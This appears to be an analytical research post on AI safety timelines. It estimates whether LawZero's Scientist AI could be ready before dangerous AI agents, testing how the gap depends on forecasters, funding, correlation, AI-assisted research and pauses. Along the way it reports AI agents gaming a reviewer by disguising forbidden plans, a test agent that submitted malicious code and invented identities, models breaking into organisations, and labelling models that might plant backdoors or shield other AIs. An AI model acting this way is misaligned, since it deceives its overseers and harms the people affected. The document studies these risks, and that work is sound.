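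A reader suggested basing the date for alignment on how long comparable projects took, perhaps using old grants from American research agencies. The authors replied that they planned something similar with mathematics problems. The same outside view moved version A's date back by six months, and it seems a much better starting point than an estimate made at a whiteboard.

Other writers doubt that time is the main difficulty. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from If Anyone Builds It, stresses "the lethality of mistakes" with a superintelligent AI as much as the time needed. It gives the example of astronomers, who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. They could be wrong for centuries without disaster. If companies wrongly agreed in 2028 that a guardrail worked, the formula would count it as arriving in time, although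 it would protect nobody.

### Common mistakes

Choosing the wrong pair of end points is still the easiest way to get the answer one wants. With the dates above, a supporter can make Scientist AI appear almost four years early by comparing version A with superintelligence on Lifland's August forecast. A critic can make it appear more than five years late by comparing version D with the hacking agents of September 2026. *Safety timelines* has a milder form of the critic's problem, since it compares a complete solution to alignment with AI that only has to pass a fairly easy set of tests. Zvi warns that people mean different milestones when they talk about "timelines", so two forecasts with the same date may not agree.

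Another mistake is to treat a date from a story as a median. On AXRP, Lifland explained that writing AI 2027 meant trading plausibility against detail, because each specific claim makes the whole story less likely to come true. A story that follows the most likely event at each step also tends to run early, since it leaves out the occasional very long delay. If a project's completion time is lognormal with a log-scale standard deviation of 0.6, its most likely finish comes at 70% of the median, or after 2.8 years when the median is four.

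A scenario date needs adjusting for how fast events have actually moved:

adjusted date = publication date + (scenario date − publication date) / pace.

AI 2027 puts superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after publication. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which moves superintelligence to about May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo's preliminary July figure of 75% gives November 2028. Version D's gap is about four years with the unadjusted date and a little over three with the July figure. Using the unadjusted date is less of a problem than it was, because the same forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. But the unadjusted date matches their current forecast only by coincidence, and may no longer match after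 their next update.

People also drop the conditions attached to a forecast. One researcher complained that *Safety timelines* had listed his 30% as the chance of disaster if people build AGI by having AI systems debate each other. His figure was for one specific way of writing the code, and he would have said something like 10% for debate in general. *Safety timelines* corrected the error and noted that many published estimates of the chance of disaster already include some benefit from safety research, usually implicitly. Reducing such an estimate again for a possible solution counts some of that benefit twice.

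The condition that matters most for Scientist AI is the absence of a deliberate slowdown, which the forecasts from Kokotajlo and Lifland assume. C's 6% chance against the end of 2027 depends on it. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays the danger by three years. In that case C's chance is about 51%, and the overall chance is

0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 51% ≈ 20%.

Three quarters of C's chance then comes from the less likely case. *When you plan according to your AI timelines should you put*…, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about alignment in general. It expects that in most cases where people build aligned AGI, they will have gained time first, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI to help negotiate a delay. Given eventual success, it puts the chance that they gain more than five years this way above 80%. This is a reason for LawZero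 to keep working on C even if the median forecast makes it late, since C is most likely to be useful if somebody slows the race, though it isn't evidence that a slowdown is likely.

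## Testing how far the gap depends on its assumptions

In the base case, version C of Scientist AI, the frontier-scale predictor, is ready in January 2031. That is two and a half years after July 2028, the task-horizon method's forecast date for AI automating AI research, and C has a 14% chance of coming first. Recalculating with one input changed and the rest kept at their base values shows which assumptions matter most. The chances below all come from the same lognormal formula, with both spreads at 0.6.

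### Changing one input at a time

The gap depends on which version of Scientist AI is the end point. With the fine-tuned guardrail (version A) instead of version C, the gap disappears and Scientist AI's chance of coming first rises to 50%. With the agent (version D), the gap grows to 3.5 years and the chance falls to 9%.

The choice of which danger to compare C with matters slightly more. Agents reached severe cyber capability by September 2026, so C is 4.3 years late for that danger and has no chance of coming first. Superintelligence would come some time after AI automates AI research. If the interval is Kokotajlo's one year, C has a 31% chance of coming before superintelligence. If it is Lifland's 2.3 years, superintelligence arrives in about November 2030 and C's chance is 49%.

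The choice of forecaster also makes a large difference. C has a 6% chance of coming before Kokotajlo's latest date, the end of 2027. Extrapolating from Naam's figures for OpenAI's staff puts the danger in January 2031, which gives C a 50% chance. The expert panel's date of 2050, which deserves the least weight, gives 98%. If the panel is excluded, the choice of forecaster affects the result about as much as the choice of end point.

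C's arrival date depends on how soon it is funded, and without funding it never arrives. A large company that already had the chips would save about 16 months, which would bring C forward to September 2029 and raise its chance to 26%. If raising the billions takes three years instead of one, C slips to January 2033 and its chance falls to 6%.

The software that rewrites the training data has less effect on the date. It could plausibly take 3 to 18 months, and C's chance is 15% if it takes 3 months and 9% if it takes 18. The greater risk is that the software never works well enough. LawZero can't skip this step. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody could train a Scientist AI without any verified claims, because the network needs them to learn how to state what is true rather than what somebody said.

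If the rewriting fails, C loses only 14 points because it started with only 14. It would lose 45 points against Lifland's April date of mid-2030, and 98 against the panel's date. So for someone who expects the danger late, the main question is whether Scientist AI works at all. LawZero can test the rewriting assumption sooner than most of the others, since the rewriting software is one of the first things Bengio plans to release.

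### When the two dates move together

The two times probably aren't independent, although the formula has so far treated them that way. If AI becomes good at research sooner than expected, dangerous agents arrive sooner, but LawZero's engineers also get better tools. A chip shortage would delay both dangerous agents and Scientist AI.

Let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of the two times. The standard deviation of their difference is then

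√(s_S² + s_D² − 2ρ × s_S × s_D).

With both spreads at 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the combined spread falls from 0.85 to 0.6. In the base case, the calculation becomes −0.92 / 0.6 = −1.53, and C's chance falls from 14% to about 6%. Against mid-2030, it becomes −0.105 / 0.6 = −0.18, and the chance falls only from 45% to about 43%.

In the base case, Version C's median development time is 2.5 times as long as the median time until dangerous AI agents arrive. C can come first only if its development goes unusually well, the agents take unusually long, or both. Correlation between the two times makes it less likely that one is early while the other is late, which cuts C's chance of coming first by more than half. Against the mid-2030 forecast, C's median time is only about 10% longer than the agents', so C needs only slightly favorable timing to come first, which is still common when the two times are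 correlated. Correlation helps the side that is already ahead. For example, it raises Version A's chance of coming first against Lifland's August forecast of January 2030 from 78% to 86%.

If AI halves both remaining times, the gap in years also halves, but C still needs 2.5 times as long as dangerous agents do, so its chance stays at 14%. This weakens a common defence of slow safety research, that AI will speed it up too.

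The correlation could also be negative. A frightening incident might lead governments to slow the development of agents and give LawZero more money, which would delay the danger and bring C forward. With ρ = −0.5, C's chance in the base case is 19%.

A speed-up that the danger date doesn't already include would really help C, and there is a case for adding one. The task-horizon trend already includes the help AI companies get from their own systems, while the estimate for C relies partly on research programmes that began before AI could do much of a programmer's work. C would have to arrive 2.5 times as fast to reach even odds in the base case.

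AI tools alone probably can't achieve that. The average durations of the five steps leading to C add up to 62 months, and about 28 of those are spent raising money and obtaining chips. If AI doubled the speed of everything else, the total would fall to 45 months, making the whole programme about 1.4 times as fast and raising C's chance to 24%. Even if AI did all the research instantly, the remaining 28 months would limit the speed-up to 2.2 times. These figures are rough because some of the steps can overlap, but LawZero's slowest steps are mostly ones a coding agent can't do.

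### How much AI speeds up safety research

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* raised the question of whether language models could help alignment researchers as much as they help the people building the next models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, has since tested this on ten faults in language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour and checked its benchmark scores before trying again.

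The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults, including on a benchmark they hadn't known about. Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after about six hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

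The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't improve their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. But the agents were also cheap. At about $4 an hour each, running five of them for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics chips. That would pay for about 6.4 hours of one researcher's work at the $150 an hour they earned.

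LawZero's work on version A is quite similar to what these agents did. The rewriting step is different, because a benchmark can't easily show whether the network has learned what "X is true" means in politics. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some faults appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test of a new method takes much longer.

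The same agents can also improve the patches that companies apply to ordinary models, which makes LawZero's task harder. Version A will have to beat whatever method Claude can find in a weekend, and if the patches look good enough, companies will see less reason to try something new.

### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

AI help could also bring the danger date forward. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their simplest calculation, acceleration sustains itself if

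return to research × e × 6.5 > 1,

where e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. The 6.5 comes from past data on how the index rises with training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms raise it in the same way. They set the return to research at 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The threshold for e is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15%.

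They estimate e at about 9%, using a reported productivity gain that they think is probably too high. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. A smaller gain would make e lower.

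If this is right, a date based on steady doublings is a reasonable base case, and there is no need yet to assume runaway progress. But Cunningham and colleagues also think e has been rising, and they published in September, before METR's report on Anthropic. They have almost no direct data on e, and their calculation leaves out the extra revenue from better AI, which companies can spend on chips.

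The November finding that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7 doesn't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition, in which the strength of the feedback has to exceed the rate at which further progress gets harder. Progress can be fast even if that condition isn't met, and a company can meet it before anyone notices an acceleration.

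In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to replacing its research staff and hadn't crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. The later estimate of 1.7 is also less than a doubling. So AI is clearly speeding up the companies' research, but the evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration is still weak.

Several things could prevent one. AI may first improve whatever is easy to check, and some of those improvements have low limits. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, better code can at most double its speed. Companies may also run short of chips for experiments. These limits apply to LawZero as well, and a chip shortage would affect it more.

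### Who has the best tools and the most chips

LawZero can rent many of the models that the AI companies use, but not always the best ones. Stanford HAI (2026) found that in March the top closed model led the top open-weight model by 3.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2024. LawZero may also face restrictions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes safeguards on "frontier LLM development" that switch to an Opus model. If these safeguards apply to outside groups training a frontier-scale predictor, LawZero would have to do its hardest work with a weaker assistant than Anthropic's staff have.

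Limited access to chips is a bigger disadvantage than limited access to models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. An assistant that suggests twenty good experiments a day is much less useful to a group with only enough chips to run one.

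AI help therefore probably shortens the companies' remaining time by a larger factor than LawZero's. This would lower C's chance, even though LawZero also works faster. If AI makes the companies twice as fast as the base case assumes and LawZero 1.4 times as fast, the danger is 0.8 years away, C is 2.9 years away, and C's chance is about 6%.

### Using untrusted AI to build a trustworthy one

Bengio has urged companies not to let untrusted AI design its successors, but he plans to use existing language models to label the training data for Scientist AI, and LawZero will be under pressure to let them write much of its code. His argument also applies to LawZero, because if a deceptive model can plant a backdoor in a company's next agent, it can plant one in LawZero's predictor.

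The labelling is a weak point because the safety theorem requires that nothing in training respond to the consequences of the predictor's answers. If the labelling model acts to protect other AI systems, as Bengio thinks some models do, it could label evidence against them as mere claims and evidence in their favour as fact. The training objective would still ignore consequences, but the labels would have been chosen for their consequences, and the predictor could learn false conclusions from them without being dishonest itself.

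Agents already cheat at this kind of work. Chen and colleagues caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent only retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. But in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan so the reviewer would approve it. None of those eight reached the top three, but the reviewer was itself a copy of Claude, and the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

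Lu and Bengio describe a more serious case from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given an agent internet access and switched off some of its safeguards. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, invented online identities to support the change, and kept pressing the project's maintainer even after someone had identified the code as harmful.

Anthropic has meanwhile tried something close to what Bengio warns against. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the corrected model reached 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressively fast, but the result is only as good as the audit. Anthropic admitted in its review of the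 incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations that its audits before release hadn't detected misalignment that serious. It also found that the biased reasoning behind the incidents had become less common in newer models, so the models used for this kind of work may be getting safer.

LawZero can reduce the risk. Its engineers can decide how to label a whole database at once, which leaves the model fewer decisions. They can compare labels from models made by different companies, which are less likely to share a hidden preference. They can also read the code themselves, but this takes time, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If engineers spend half their time writing code and half reviewing it, an AI that writes code ten times as fast makes the whole job only 1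 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

An organisation that takes Bengio's warning seriously will review AI's work more than its rivals do, so AI will speed it up less. I think he can use AI for labelling and routine code, where people can check samples, and refuse to let it choose the training objective, without contradicting his warning. But that policy gives up part of the speed-up that C depends on.

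### Adoption by a large AI company

A company that adopted Scientist AI could supply the chips, the engineers and its best internal models at once. Adoption alone would make C ready in September 2029. If the company also used AI help to do the remaining work twice as fast, C would be ready in about April 2028, slightly before dangerous agents, with a 56% chance of coming first. Neither change alone would put C ahead, so varying one input at a time understates the importance of adoption. Doubling the speed is a generous assumption, though, because much of the last stage is spent waiting for training runs to finish.

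Now that the mathematics is public, Bengio's main explanation for why no company has tried Scientist AI is that competition leaves them no attention to spare. That is at least plausible. In March, Stanford HAI put the four leading companies within 25 points of one another on a chess-style rating scale, which means that people prefer the top model to the fourth in only about 54% of comparisons. With a lead that small, a company could easily lose its place by diverting its best people for a year.

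Wiblin's doubts about Scientist AI's capability suggest a simpler explanation, that the companies don't expect it to work. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) also mentions critics who suspect that the approach would be less technically solid in practice than in theory. The companies' silence is only weak evidence for the critics' view, because a company that was too busy to look at the approach would be just as silent as one that had found a flaw in it.

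Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might have more reason to try. If a company puts a fifth of its staff on Scientist AI for a year and the project fails, it loses roughly two and a half months of progress. That could wipe out the lead of a company two months ahead, but it would matter less to a company already a year behind, which could overtake everybody if the project succeeded. Bengio found this plausible but didn't name a candidate. Companies that are far behind may lack the computing power for a frontier-scale run, and access to that computing power is the main reason for wanting a company to adopt the method.

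The timing is also difficult. A cautious company would want to see results from the small demonstration (version B) before committing to the frontier-scale stage, but the middle estimate for B is August 2028, a month after the base-case danger date. To be ready by July 2028, the company would have to start that stage by about July 2027, without those results.

Governments could change companies' incentives. Bengio expects that governments will find it easier to require proof of safety once someone has shown that a safe and competitive system is possible. He also expects that making companies liable for harm would make them more interested in such a system. Both measures would probably take years, and the proof requirement also has to wait for a demonstration.

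### Delaying the agents

The changes so far have mostly concerned Scientist AI, but the forecast date for dangerous AI agents can also move. Two leading companies briefly slowed down in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said at the end of that month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI went further and paused training with tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

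Pauses of a few weeks hardly affect the calculation, since a two-week delay raises C's chance by about half a percentage point. Even a three-month industry-wide halt would raise it only from 14% to 18%, and a halt at one company would do less because its rivals would carry on. METR's November report, which covers the weeks of Anthropic's pause, still found that the company's progress had been faster since October 2025 than before.

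Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a much longer delay, "an extra year or two". That would make a real difference.

| Danger date without a delay | C's chance with no delay | With one extra year | With two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 6% | 22% | 38% |
| July 2028 | 14% | 31% | 45% |
| January 2030 | 38% | 51% | 61% |

In the base case, two years reduce the gap to six months. They help C more than immediate adoption by a large company would, and they give version A an 83% chance of coming first.

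These figures assume that a two-year agreement delays the danger by two full years, but the delay might be shorter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If chip production continued during the agreement, companies would resume training with about eleven times as many chips as when they stopped, and might make up some of the lost time. An agreement that limited chips as well as training would avoid this, but it could also stop anyone from building the cluster that C needs.

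A limit on training alone would interfere less with C. The frontier-scale stage takes about a year, so in the base case it would begin around January 2030, after a pause covering 2027 and 2028. LawZero could spend those two years on the small models and the rewriting software, which are far below frontier scale.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic called in June for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. No company has much reason to stop for a year while its rivals continue, so a long delay probably depends on a mechanism like this. Bengio also wants more research on verification, because the United States and China wouldn't trust each other's promises.

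A delay could also come without an agreement. In the first of three Anthropic scenarios summarised by The Decoder, shortages of energy or chips make progress level off, though Anthropic thinks this unlikely. Local opposition might cause such a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues report that this opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But an energy shortage would slow C too, so it would help Scientist AI much less than a pause aimed at agents would.

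### The assumptions in order

The table ranks the assumptions by how many percentage points each one moves C's chance of coming first. Each row changes only one assumption from the base case, in which the gap is 2.5 years and the chance is 14%.

| Rank | Assumption | Values tried | Gap in years | Chance of coming first | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecaster | Kokotajlo (end of 2027) to expert panel (2050) | +3.0 to −19 | 6% to 98% | 92 (44 without the panel) |
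| 2 | Danger threshold | Severe cyber capability to superintelligence | +4.3 to +0.2 | 0% to 49% | 49 |
| 3 | End point | Version D to version A | +3.5 to 0 | 9% to 50% | 41 |
| 4 | Delay of agents | None to two years | +2.5 to +0.5 | 14% to 45% | 31 |
| 5 | Funding | Nobody pays to a large company adopts it now | Never ready to +1.2 | 0% to 26% | 26 |
| 6 | Rewriting step | Fails to finished in three months | Never ready to +2.3 | 0% to 15% | 15 |
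| 7 | Correlation between the two times | +0.5 to −0.5 | +2.5 throughout | 6% to 19% | 13 |
| 8 | Extra AI help for LawZero alone | None to research twice as fast | +2.5 to +1.3 | 14% to 24% | 10 |
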